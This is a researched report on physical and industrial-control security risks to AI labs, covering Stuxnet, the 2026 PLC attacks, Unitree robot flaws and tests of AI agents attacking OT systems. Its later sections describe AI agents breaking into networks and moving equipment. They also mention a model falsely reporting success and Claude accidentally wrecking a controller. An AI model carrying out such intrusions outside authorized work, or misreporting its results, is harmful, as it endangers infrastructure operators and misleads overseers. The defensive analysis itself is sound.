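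CyrusOne at first blamed a chiller plant failure that affected several cooling units. It later found, according to press reports on its analysis, that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The site had spare cooling equipment, but the mistake affected more than one unit at once. CME had a backup data center near New York but decided not to switch to it because early information suggested that the outage would be short. No public total exists for traders' losses, and trading was light because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

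The fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon did far more lasting damage. On September 26, 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries out of a server room to keep them away from the servers when one caught fire. Police later concluded that the workers had not fully cut the power before disconnecting the batteries.

Firefighters took about 22 hours to put the fire out completely. It destroyed 96 government computer systems, and more than 600 others went offline because the center had to shut down. Full restoration took about three months. A storage service for civil servants permanently lost 858 terabytes of files. Officials said the service had no outside backup because it was too large.

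In both cases people working on the equipment made mistakes, so the accidents show how disruptive a failure can be but not how easily an intruder could cause one. The length of the outage depended heavily on how much equipment and data survived. CME's computers were intact and could resume once the building had cooled, while South Korea had to replace equipment and had no other copy of some of its data.

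### What an interruption costs a training run

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so if some chips stop, the rest usually have to wait. A loss of cooling across the whole building stops everything.

Labs limit the loss by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the run needs to continue, such as its place in the training data. After a failure, the lab loads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since. If it saves a checkpoint every hour and failures come at random times, it loses an average of half an hour of work per failure.

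Labs need checkpoints even when the building works properly, because chips and cables often fail. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Most of those failures affected a small part of the system, and the lab could replace the faulty machine and carry on. But a cooling failure can also overheat the spare machines in the same room.

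The basic cost of a building-wide outage is the number of chips times the hourly price of a chip times the hours lost. The hours lost are the length of the outage plus, on average, half the time between checkpoints. For a lab with 100,000 chips worth $2 an hour each, a ten-hour outage would cost $2 million in idle chips and, with hourly checkpoints, another $100,000 in repeated work. Checkpointing every ten minutes instead would reduce the total by only about $83,000. Checkpoints keep a failure from wiping out weeks of training, but they don't shorten the time the chips sit idle.

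A ten-hour outage would be a nuisance to a lab that trains a model for months, but one as long as South Korea's would be serious. At the same assumed price, 90 days of idle chips would cost about $430 million, though the lab would presumably move the training run elsewhere much sooner if it could find enough chips. The delay might hurt the lab more than the expense, especially if a competitor kept training. Customers would also lose access to any models that ran in the same building.

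A lab that keeps all its checkpoints next to its training chips could lose both in one fire, as South Korea's civil servants lost their files. Keeping a copy in another building protects against this, but each checkpoint contains the model's weights, so each copy gives a thief another place to steal them from. Encrypting the copies and storing the keys elsewhere reduces that risk, but the lab can use the copies after a fire only if the keys survive too.

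## Industrial controllers: Stuxnet and the PLC attacks of 2026

The hackers at the Israeli food plant turned off the freezer alerts. Saboteurs who control a PLC can go further and keep the operators' screens looking normal while the machinery breaks. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. In 2026 US agencies reported that hackers linked to Iran had altered what operators saw at American water, energy and government facilities.

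This kind of deception works because operators seldom look at a pump or motor directly. Their screens show readings stored in the PLC's memory, and the same PLC usually controls the machine. An attacker who rewrites the PLC's program can therefore change both what the machine does and what the screens show. A second screen doesn't help if it gets its readings from the same PLC.

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

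Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US and Israel had developed Stuxnet to damage Iran's centrifuges, in a program that began in 2006. The article relied on unnamed participants, and the US had not admitted using such a weapon. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D’Ascanio, 2015) reprints much of the article for students of the law of war. According to the article, the developers first used a smaller program to map how the enrichment plant's computers controlled the centrifuges. They then rehearsed the attack in US government laboratories, on centrifuges that Libya had given up.

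The control systems specialist Ralph Langner analyzed the code and found two different attacks. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the earlier one interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges to raise the gas pressure inside them. The later one sped the rotors up or slowed them down for less than an hour, about once a month.

The two attacks stayed hidden in different ways, which popular accounts often confuse. The earlier version recorded normal readings and played them back during an attack, but Langner found that the later version did not. It paused the controller's regular program, so the readings in memory stopped updating, and any screen that fetched the rotor speed would have shown the last value from before the attack. Rotors normally run at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would not have looked odd. Langner could not confirm that Natanz displayed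 rotor speeds from these controllers.

Officials told the Times that the attacks that made centrifuges spin out of control also sent false signals to the control room. This account doesn't fit the findings of Langner, who is the better source on what the code did because he worked from it. The officials were in a better position to know its purpose, and one said the idea was that the Iranians "would blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence."

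This apparently worked for some time. David Sanger, who wrote the article, said in an interview quoted by Harvard's Belfer Center that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. But Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because at least 164 rotors slowed almost to a stop and then sped up again.

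### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage is about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but its sources disagree about when they were lost. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used UN inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but also considered others, such as a badly made batch. The Times gave almost the same number but dated the loss to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after security researchers discovered Stuxnet. There may have been two losses, or one of the dates may be wrong. Iran's president admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

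Iran's centrifuges broke often even without sabotage. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* puts the failure rate at about 10 percent a year. At that rate, about 220 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz at its peak would fail in three months. The loss of 1,000 within a few months was therefore unusual, but that doesn't establish the cause.

Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, objected that Iran's production of enriched uranium had remained steady. Steady production is weak evidence that no centrifuges were damaged, but better evidence that the damage did not cripple the program. Iran could replace damaged centrifuges because, by Langner's count, it had about 5,000 in stock in the summer of 2010, in addition to the 4,000 or so that were running.

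Langner estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran by two years. He argued that its developers deliberately avoided destroying centrifuges en masse because they wanted to wear them out and make the engineers doubt their own competence. But he acknowledged that no outsider knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause.

### How Stuxnet crossed the air gap

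The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry Stuxnet in. There are at least three accounts of how this happened:

- The Times reported that an Iranian brought it in unwittingly on a USB drive. "It turns out there is always an idiot around," a source told the paper, as quoted by ProPublica.
- Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence got into the plant by posing as a mechanic and delivered it on a USB drive.
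- The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant later reported that a Dutch engineer had installed a water pump that carried it, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. Langner replied that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet.

More than one account could be true, since the developers sent in several versions of Stuxnet over the years. All three accounts rely on sources that outsiders can't check. In all three, the air gap failed because someone who could enter the plant brought something in.

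Stuxnet also spread beyond Natanz, eventually infecting roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Officials told the Times that a coding error had let it spread from the centrifuge controls to an engineer's computer. Langner considers this technically impossible, because an infected controller did not contain the part of Stuxnet that spread between computers. He attributes the spread to contractors who took their infected laptops from Natanz to other clients and connected them there, in some cases perhaps to other air-gapped networks.

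### The 2026 campaign against American controllers

On April 7, 2026, six US agencies warned that hackers were tampering with PLCs connected to the internet. On July 22, the Treasury joined them in issuing a revised version, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026, advisory AA26-097A). The tampering affected organizations including water and wastewater utilities, energy companies, and government facilities such as those of municipalities.

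The hackers used the manufacturers' own programming software, which engineers use for maintenance, to connect to poorly secured controllers. The April version confirmed attacks only on Rockwell Automation's Allen-Bradley controllers. By July the agencies had also seen the hackers target Schneider Electric and Siemens equipment, and they warned that other brands might be at risk.

In April the FBI reported that the hackers had copied the controllers' program files and manipulated the data on operators' screens. In July the agencies reported more serious tampering, saying the hackers had also changed or deleted parts of the programs. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to the operators. At one site, the altered program still performed its ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

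The agencies reported that the activity caused disruption and financial loss "in a few cases," but they described no equipment that broke while the screens looked normal. The 2026 campaign is therefore good evidence that hackers have tried this kind of sabotage in the US, but weaker evidence of the physical damage it can cause.

The agencies "assess" that the hackers are affiliated with Iran but give no confidence level. They use the word "likely" only about the motive, which they link to the war between Iran and the US and Israel. They had earlier reported similar attacks by CyberAv3ngers, also known as Shahid Kaveh, the unit that France blamed for the refrigeration attacks of October. In the advisory, they do not explicitly attribute the new attacks to the same unit.

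#### The water outages of late July

Days after the revision, a more visible series of attacks began. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described them in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Water utilities in at least seven states reported incidents from July 27 onward, and some lost water pressure or had flooding. The hackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which left operators unable to monitor or control the equipment. At least one organization also found changes to its PLC programs. Operators with a blank screen could at least tell that something was wrong, and many of them could switch to running the equipment by hand.

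The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit. US officials said Iran was likely behind attacks on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, but intelligence agencies had not reached a definite conclusion (*Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was responsible and blamed the state government. Three weeks later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects. On December 4, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that a group linked to Iran had expanded its capabilities.

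### An isolated plant and exposed controllers

Stuxnet's developers spent years on one isolated plant. De Volkskrant heard that the program cost $1 billion to $2 billion, though two security specialists doubted the figure. The developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, centrifuges to practice on and a way past the air gap. The hackers of 2026 needed none of this to reach their targets, because the controllers were connected to the internet.

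The security company Palo Alto Networks found that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building up servers and engineering software for several brands of controller, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The company says the group both changed programs and falsified readings. The group prepared to work with many kinds of equipment, whereas Stuxnet's developers had to learn one plant extremely well.

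Langner predicted in 2013 that others would copy Stuxnet's methods, and argued that they wouldn't need a state's resources. The 2026 campaign only partly supports this, since a state apparently backed the hackers. But it does show that falsifying what operators see no longer takes a project on the scale of Stuxnet, even before considering AI models that can write attack scripts.

An AI lab's cooling and power controls probably fall between the two cases. They are less exposed than a small town's water pumps, but few have a real air gap, and integrators often need remote access. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups provided by outside companies, which may have let the hackers reuse one successful attack at many sites. A lab that uses the same integrator for several buildings could be vulnerable in the same way.

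### What people carry across an air gap

Even a fully air-gapped network needs new software, spare parts and repairs. At a lab, the integrator's technician may bring a laptop that was connected to another client's building the day before. A replacement controller comes with software already installed. The air gap keeps out people who can only attack over the internet, but it doesn't check what authorized people bring in.

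A lab can reduce this risk by keeping its own laptops for programming controllers and never letting them leave the site. It can also check new software and equipment on a separate test network before they enter the isolated one. These measures take time and will annoy contractors, especially when something breaks at night. They would probably have hindered Stuxnet, but might not have stopped a state that could recruit an engineer.

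The engineering firm in the German office building recovered quickly because it had kept a copy of the original programming. But if a lab makes its copy after an intruder has changed the program, restoring that copy also restores the sabotage. The agencies therefore tell owners to check a backup for malicious changes before using it, and to compare the program running on each controller with a known good version.

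### Independent sensors and hard-wired limits

Operators can catch a false reading by measuring the same thing with a second sensor that has its own wiring and alarm, independent of the PLC. If the two readings disagree, someone inspects the machine. The temperature sensors that saved the French blood service's stock worked on this principle. The second sensor loses much of its value if an integrator later connects it to the BMS for convenience, because an intruder in the BMS may be able to change both readings.

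Data centers already have a partial second measurement, because server chips measure their own temperature and usually report it through the IT equipment. If the BMS shows a cool room while thousands of chips report overheating, staff should trust the chip readings. But the chips can't detect high pressure in a chiller or a hot battery in the UPS room, so the lab needs separate sensors there.

Some faults can wreck equipment before anyone has time to react, so industrial plants have protection systems that act only when a measurement becomes dangerous. A hard-wired limit does this without relying on a programmable controller. For example, a pressure switch wired into a compressor's power circuit can cut the power at a fixed pressure, whatever the PLC commands. An intruder can't change that pressure over the network, and the same limit would restrain an AI model that adjusted the cooling.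 At the Israeli food plant, the hackers changed the safety limits stored in the freezer controllers, so a switch of this kind might have saved the compressors.

Stuxnet's earlier version took control of the programmable controllers that ran the protection system at Natanz. The later version left that system alone. Albright and colleagues thought safety systems outside Stuxnet's control might have saved some of the centrifuges.

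Some PLCs also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their program when set to "run". The agencies advise owners to leave it there except during updates, and to check the program first, since the switch would otherwise lock a malicious one in place. Someone then has to go to the controller for every update, which is one reason an integrator might leave the switch in a position that allows remote changes.

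Hard-wired limits also have drawbacks. A limit that is too strict stops healthy equipment. Stopping a compressor to protect it reduces a data center's cooling, so the lab needs enough spare capacity to manage without that compressor. Limits also do not prevent sabotage that stays within them, such as running pumps slightly too hard for months. If Langner is right about Stuxnet's purpose, its developers wanted this kind of slow wear. To notice such wear, a lab would need independent measurements and someone who regularly compared them with the controllers' readings.

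## Networked robots: the Unitree findings of 2025

Unlike pumps, breakers and fixed security cameras, a commercial robot carries cameras, microphones and radios around the building, and it usually keeps a connection to its manufacturer's servers. In September 2025 researchers published two sets of findings about robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of several models, and an attack using it could spread from robot to robot. The security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the owner. Both findings came from researchers examining robots, not from attacks on users.

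### What a robot brings into a building

The G1 costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists its sensors, including a depth camera, two microphones, a satellite positioning receiver and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The robot combines their readings into a three-dimensional map to navigate. Its computer has eight processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, enough to run other people's software alongside its own.

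A lab can point a fixed camera at a doorway and away from the desks, but a robot carries its camera past both. The map it uses for navigation is also a floor plan of every room it has visited. Its radios move with it, so even if an attacker has to be nearby, the robot might walk within range of a visitor in the lobby.

Some AI labs work on robots. Google DeepMind, for example, develops models that control robots and tests them on real machines. Paganini writes that research labs and universities increasingly use robots like the G1. A robotics team may keep several in one room, near the researchers' screens and whiteboards. A lab that does no robotics research could still have a cleaning robot in its offices or a four-legged inspection robot in its data center.

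### A flaw that could spread by radio

The flaw Makris and Finisterre found affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes it as command injection, meaning that the software can execute incoming data as a command. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Every robot relied on the same built-in encryption keys, as did the door controllers at Google.

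A hijacked robot could use its Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help. Network segmentation would not stop this spread because it would bypass the building's network.

The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. They claimed that an attack could spread from robot to robot, which follows from how the flaw works, but how far it would spread depends on how close together the robots are and how many run vulnerable software. IEEE Spectrum said this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that it knew of.

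The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped replying in July, and the researchers went public on September 20. Nine days later the company wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. A second vulnerability database, GCVE, lists G1 software up to version 1.4.4 as affected in its entry *CVE-2025-35027*. That may have been the newest version at the time, so an owner with a later one should still ask Unitree whether it contains the fix.

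Makris and Finisterre had already found a problem in an older Unitree robot dog, the Go1. Anyone who found a public web service could see the robots' locations and watch live video from those that were online, without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree disputed that this was a backdoor, meaning a deliberate hidden way in. In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it called the problem a vulnerability and said hackers had illegally obtained the key to another company's remote access service. Unitree's intent is unclear from the public evidence. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that deliberate flaws and sloppy development would be "equally bad."

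### What the G1 sent to outside servers

Mayoral-Vilches, who founded Alias Robotics, recorded ten minutes of a G1's outgoing data on September 9, 2025. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two servers that his report places on Chinese networks. Every five minutes it sent a status message with its battery readings, orientation, joint positions and temperatures, and a list of running programs. Mayoral-Vilches found no request for consent or way to opt out.

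Whether the robot also sent sound or pictures is much less certain. According to the report's summary, the data included "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data." But in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper on the same work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that their limited inspection did not let them confirm this. They found audio and video streams inside the G1, along with software that could send video to a cloud service, but this does not establish that the robot was sending either.

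According to the report, the G1 sent about 215 kilobytes to the two servers in ten minutes. That is enough for a few seconds of low-quality video or perhaps two minutes of compressed speech, so the robot can't have been sending a continuous recording. But it is far more than the status messages would need, since three of them total only about 14 kilobytes, and the report doesn't fully account for the rest.

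The report also gives transfer rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. Sustained for ten minutes, those rates would have produced over 100 megabytes, about 500 times the amount the robot reportedly sent. The byte counts are the better guide, since the rates may describe short bursts or how fast the connection could have carried data.

Ten minutes on one day is a small sample, though, and the total leaves out a third server that the robot's voice assistant used. The recorded data is less reason for caution than the fact that one of the two measured connections also handles software updates. Unitree, or an intruder in its systems, could use that connection to change what the robots send after a buyer has tested them.

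The measurements don't support Mayoral-Vilches's conclusion that putting a G1 in a building is equivalent to installing "a foreign intelligence collection platform." Alias also develops an AI security tool, and the report presents such tools as the only adequate defense. Yet the report also describes the G1's security architecture as probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so a lack of published flaws in a more expensive brand may only mean that fewer people have looked for them.

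The researchers also installed Alias's AI agent on the G1's own computer and directed it at Unitree's servers. It identified the robot's connections, found weaknesses and planned an attack. The servers rejected a login without credentials, and the researchers chose not to go further with the credentials the agent had found on the robot. The test showed that an attacker could use a robot's computer to prepare attacks, but the agent did not break into another machine.

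### More flaws and a better response in 2026

In February 2026 INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-1442*, which describes a weakness in how Unitree protects its software updates. Someone could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. The weakness appeared to affect everything Unitree sold at the time, although no method of getting an altered update onto a robot was public.

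In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in the G1, Paganini reported. As before, one of them gave full control to an attacker within Bluetooth range and could spread between robots. Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in the same room. This is better evidence than reasoning from the design, but limited evidence of what would happen in a building with dozens of robots.

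Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It closed a gap in its cloud service that the Bluetooth attack relied on and paid Laflamme $5,000. Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix. When Laflamme published on August 27, nobody had publicly verified a corrected version of the robot's software, according to SC Media.

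Laflamme warned that an intruder could listen and watch through the robot, or switch off its collision detection. A G1 weighs 90 pounds and could injure someone if it no longer avoided people.

### Strangers in control of household robots

Strangers have taken over robots in people's homes. In May 2024 Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like snippets of a voice coming from an Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum. The vacuum's app showed that someone outside the household was using the live camera and remote control, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). Swenson restarted the vacuum, but the intruder then shouted racial slurs through its speaker.

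Another Deebot chased a dog around a Los Angeles home while hackers shouted abuse, and a third, in El Paso, repeated slurs until its owners unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. The total number of victims is unclear. These owners found out because the intruders chose to be heard, but someone who only wanted to watch would have had no reason to use the speaker.

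Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites, according to the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024) reported that security researchers had warned the company about serious flaws in its robots and app. Reused passwords could explain the account break-ins, but the reported flaws gave customers with good passwords reason to worry too.

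In February 2026 an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal accidentally found a way to get floor plans and live video from other people's robot vacuums, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. He had been trying to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, using an app he built with help from AI. As in the Verkada breach, the failure was in a central service.

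### No known case of a robot as a way into a company

None of these cases shows an intruder using a robot to enter a company's network. In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches quoted a review of 89 robot security studies as reporting no known major public cyberattacks on humanoids. Alias's warning that robots could carry an attack through air-gapped facilities therefore describes a hypothetical scenario.

The scenario is still believable. An intruder with full control of a robot has a general-purpose computer inside the building, on whatever network the owner connected the robot to. The Akira group ran its ransomware from a webcam on a victim's network. Companies have far more webcams than humanoid robots, which may alone explain why the known case involves a webcam.

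### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes most electronic devices for sale in the US, stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The security agencies behind the decision warned that hostile actors could use such robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots" (FCC, 2026). According to The Decoder, the agencies cited the Go1 findings and a flaw that could have created a "humanoid botnet," so the research on Unitree directly influenced the policy. In June, the Pentagon had added Unitree to its list of companies it believes aid China's military (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*, 2026).

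AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that China accused the US of protectionism. The FCC's ban is narrower than the headline suggests, because owners can keep their robots and shops can keep selling models that the FCC had already authorized.

The restriction applies to robots based on their origin, regardless of how secure they are. To count as domestic, a robot must be assembled in the US, and US components must make up more than 65 percent of its component cost, rising to 75 percent in 2029, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). An American robot with the G1's flaws would be unaffected, while a well-protected South Korean one would need an exemption from the Pentagon. The restriction also excludes fixed industrial robots, although an AI agent moved a robot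 arm in tests by the contractor Booz Allen.

Existing rules would have stopped manufacturers from changing robots already on the market, even to fix a security flaw. The FCC waived these rules for protective software updates until at least January 1, 2029, but not for hardware changes. If a robot needed a new circuit board to fix a flaw, as Google's door controllers did, its owner might have no approved repair.

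A defense bill that the House passed in July 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). The bill would not restrict private labs or tell them how to run a robot safely, so they still have to rely on general guidance such as NIST's on operational technology.

### Running robots inside a lab

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to turn off Bluetooth. Turning off Bluetooth isn't simple, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real." A firewall can block the robot's connection to its manufacturer, but this also cuts off cloud features and automatic updates, so someone has to install security fixes by hand.

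Some of these flaws let malware spread between robots by radio, so a lab also has to consider where its robots have been. A robot returning from a trade show or a repair shop could infect the others in the room, much as a contractor's laptop can carry malware into an isolated plant. The lab can check the returning robot's software in a separate room before putting it back with the others.

A lab can keep robots out of rooms with sensitive screens or equipment and switch them off when nobody is using them, since network settings don't control what a robot sees or where it walks. It can also choose robots with a hard-wired stop button that cuts power to the motors. People need to stand clear of a humanoid before pressing the button, because a two-legged robot falls over without power.

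## AI agents tested against industrial controls in 2026

Few hackers used to have the knowledge needed to sabotage a chiller or a pump, which included what the equipment was, how its controller communicated and which commands would have a useful effect. In 2026 two companies tested how much of this knowledge an AI model can supply. In October the contractor Booz Allen reported that AI agents had found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment. In September the security company Forescout had described a much more laborious process, in which Anthropic's model Claude needed an expert's help to attack a single controller. The companies set very different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference in their results.

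### Booz Allen's eight scenarios

Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated OT lab. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in all eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the outer edge of a network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked, and they moved equipment, including a robot arm.

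The 16-minute measurement began after the outer defenses had failed and ended when the models reached the control network, so it covers only the middle of an attack. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, worded the result as if the time also included manipulating the equipment. Townsend's narrower version is safer to rely on.

Segmentation is still supposed to slow that middle stretch. In the Verkada breach, Cloudflare, a security-minded company, took about three and a half hours to disconnect its cameras after a reporter contacted it. A lab that counts on someone noticing an intruder and cutting a connection would have to act many times faster to stop an agent that needs 16 minutes.

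A perfect score is less informative than a mixed one would have been. If the models had failed some scenarios, those failures might have suggested which defenses were worth buying. The eight successes show that the models could handle what was in the lab, but not how much harder the lab would have to be before they failed.

Deliberately wrecking a machine is also harder than moving one, which is why Stuxnet's developers rehearsed. An agent that can move a robot arm has gained access, which is a large part of the work, but doing lasting damage depends on how that machine fails and whether a hard-wired limit stops it first.

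### Booz Allen's tests on ordinary networks

Booz Allen also runs a separate series of tests on IT networks, called the Cyber Weapon Index. The models in the index may not be the ones it used in the OT lab. The index is relevant to OT because BMS servers and engineers' workstations are often ordinary computers, so an agent that is good at taking over an office network has much of the skill it needs to reach the controllers behind it.

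When it launched the index in September, Booz Allen (2026) said that a leading model could break into a network and take full control of it without human guidance. By late October the index covered 30 models, and the top-ranked one, Claude Opus 5, had gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt (Booz Allen, 2026). Each model controls a real computer and issues its own commands. Booz Allen checks the results against network traffic and security logs, which guards against the false reports of success that AI models sometimes produce.

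Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused requests to attack when Booz Allen had no specially authorized account, although models that refuse to attack will still help look for flaws in software. Refusals also do little about models that people can run on their own computers, where no provider can screen or monitor their use. GLM-5.3-Flash, one such model from China, scored 70 for how far it could carry an intrusion, compared with 86 for the best American model and a previous Chinese high of 47.

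### Forescout's test on one controller

Forescout's researchers had a working attack on one PLC made by the German company WAGO, using a flaw they had discovered. They tested whether Claude could adapt the attack to a similar WAGO model. They gave Claude the original attack, the new target's firmware, analysis tools and a real controller to practice on. Claude did not have the software's source code or the debugging access that would have shown what was going wrong inside the device.

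Claude eventually got the controller to run code of the attacker's choosing without a login. This took far longer than crashing the controller, which had been comparatively easy, and the first attempts failed. Forescout reports that Claude chased false leads and analyzed unrelated code, and that several sessions ran out of context before it found the flaw. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when unsure, and showed it where the flaw was in the software. Forescout's Daniel dos Santos told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously."

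The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. That figure excludes the earlier sessions and the researchers' time, though ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes it as "just" $535.74. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

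Once Claude understood why its code kept failing, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes. Each made the controller send a harmless message over the network. A two-sentence request in an early session also led Claude to what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw.

The researchers then gave Claude a more ambitious task, building a program that would let an attacker keep control of the device remotely. While testing its attempts, Claude overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and ruined the controller. This would be a failure for a spy who wanted to stay hidden, because a technician would come to fix the dead controller, but it might be enough for a saboteur. Forescout is more immediately worried about agents that have permission to work on equipment and break it by mistake.

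Cybersecurity Dive linked the test to the summer's attacks on American water systems because those attacks also targeted PLCs. The test did not involve a water utility, and Forescout does not say that utilities use this WAGO model.

Forescout is a security vendor with an incentive to make threats look large, so its admissions about Claude's limits carry some weight. Those limits may not last. Forescout did not use Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it names as the frontier models now finding flaws at scale.

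### Why one test looked easy and the other hard

Forescout chose a difficult way to attack a controller, which required exploiting a flaw in the device's own software and writing code for that exact model. Forescout explains that attackers often don't need to do this, because they can command a PLC through the same protocols that engineers use. Most BACnet devices also accept commands from any machine on their network. The obstacles that delayed Claude for days would therefore do little to protect a typical building's cooling from an agent already on the right network.

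An earlier test with a weaker model had also shown the flexibility that Booz Allen reported. In the summer of 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research center, used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce a known attack on a simulated water treatment plant so that engineers could test defenses against it. The attack had more than 100 steps, and PNNL (2026) reported that reproducing it took three hours instead of the usual weeks. According to Anthropic, when a tool the researchers had supplied failed, Claude found another known technique that did the same job. Anthropic makes Claude and benefits from such stories, but the laboratory does not sell AI models.

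Reproducing a documented attack is easier than devising one for an unfamiliar site, so the test is better evidence that a model can work around an obstacle than that it can plan sabotage.

### What real attackers have done with AI

Real attackers have begun to use the same tools. In August 2026, US agencies issued a joint advisory about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, relays CISA's warnings that these scripts exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet.

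A script is a fixed list of commands, so the advisory is evidence that attackers used AI to write code. It does not describe an agent making its own decisions inside a plant, like the one in Booz Allen's lab. It also does not establish how much the AI contributed. The AI may have saved an experienced attacker an afternoon's work, or it may have produced a script that a beginner could not have written alone.

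An intrusion in Mexico more closely resembles what the labs tested. In January 2026, an intruder already inside the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey used Claude to explore it. Claude identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial equipment, then researched how to get in, according to the security company Dragos, as reported in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (Process Online, 2026) describes the utility as one victim in a larger series of break-ins at Mexican government organizations, in which the intruder also used OpenAI's GPT models. Another security company, Gambit Security, had recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials, so the evidence of AI use goes beyond guesses based on writing style.

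The Mexican case is the most useful of these for an AI lab. The intruder started on office computers, and the model identified which machines on the network were industrial. A facilities engineer could have done this easily, but a hacker who had only attacked offices might have overlooked the gateway because they didn't recognize it.

### Laboratory conditions and commercial motives

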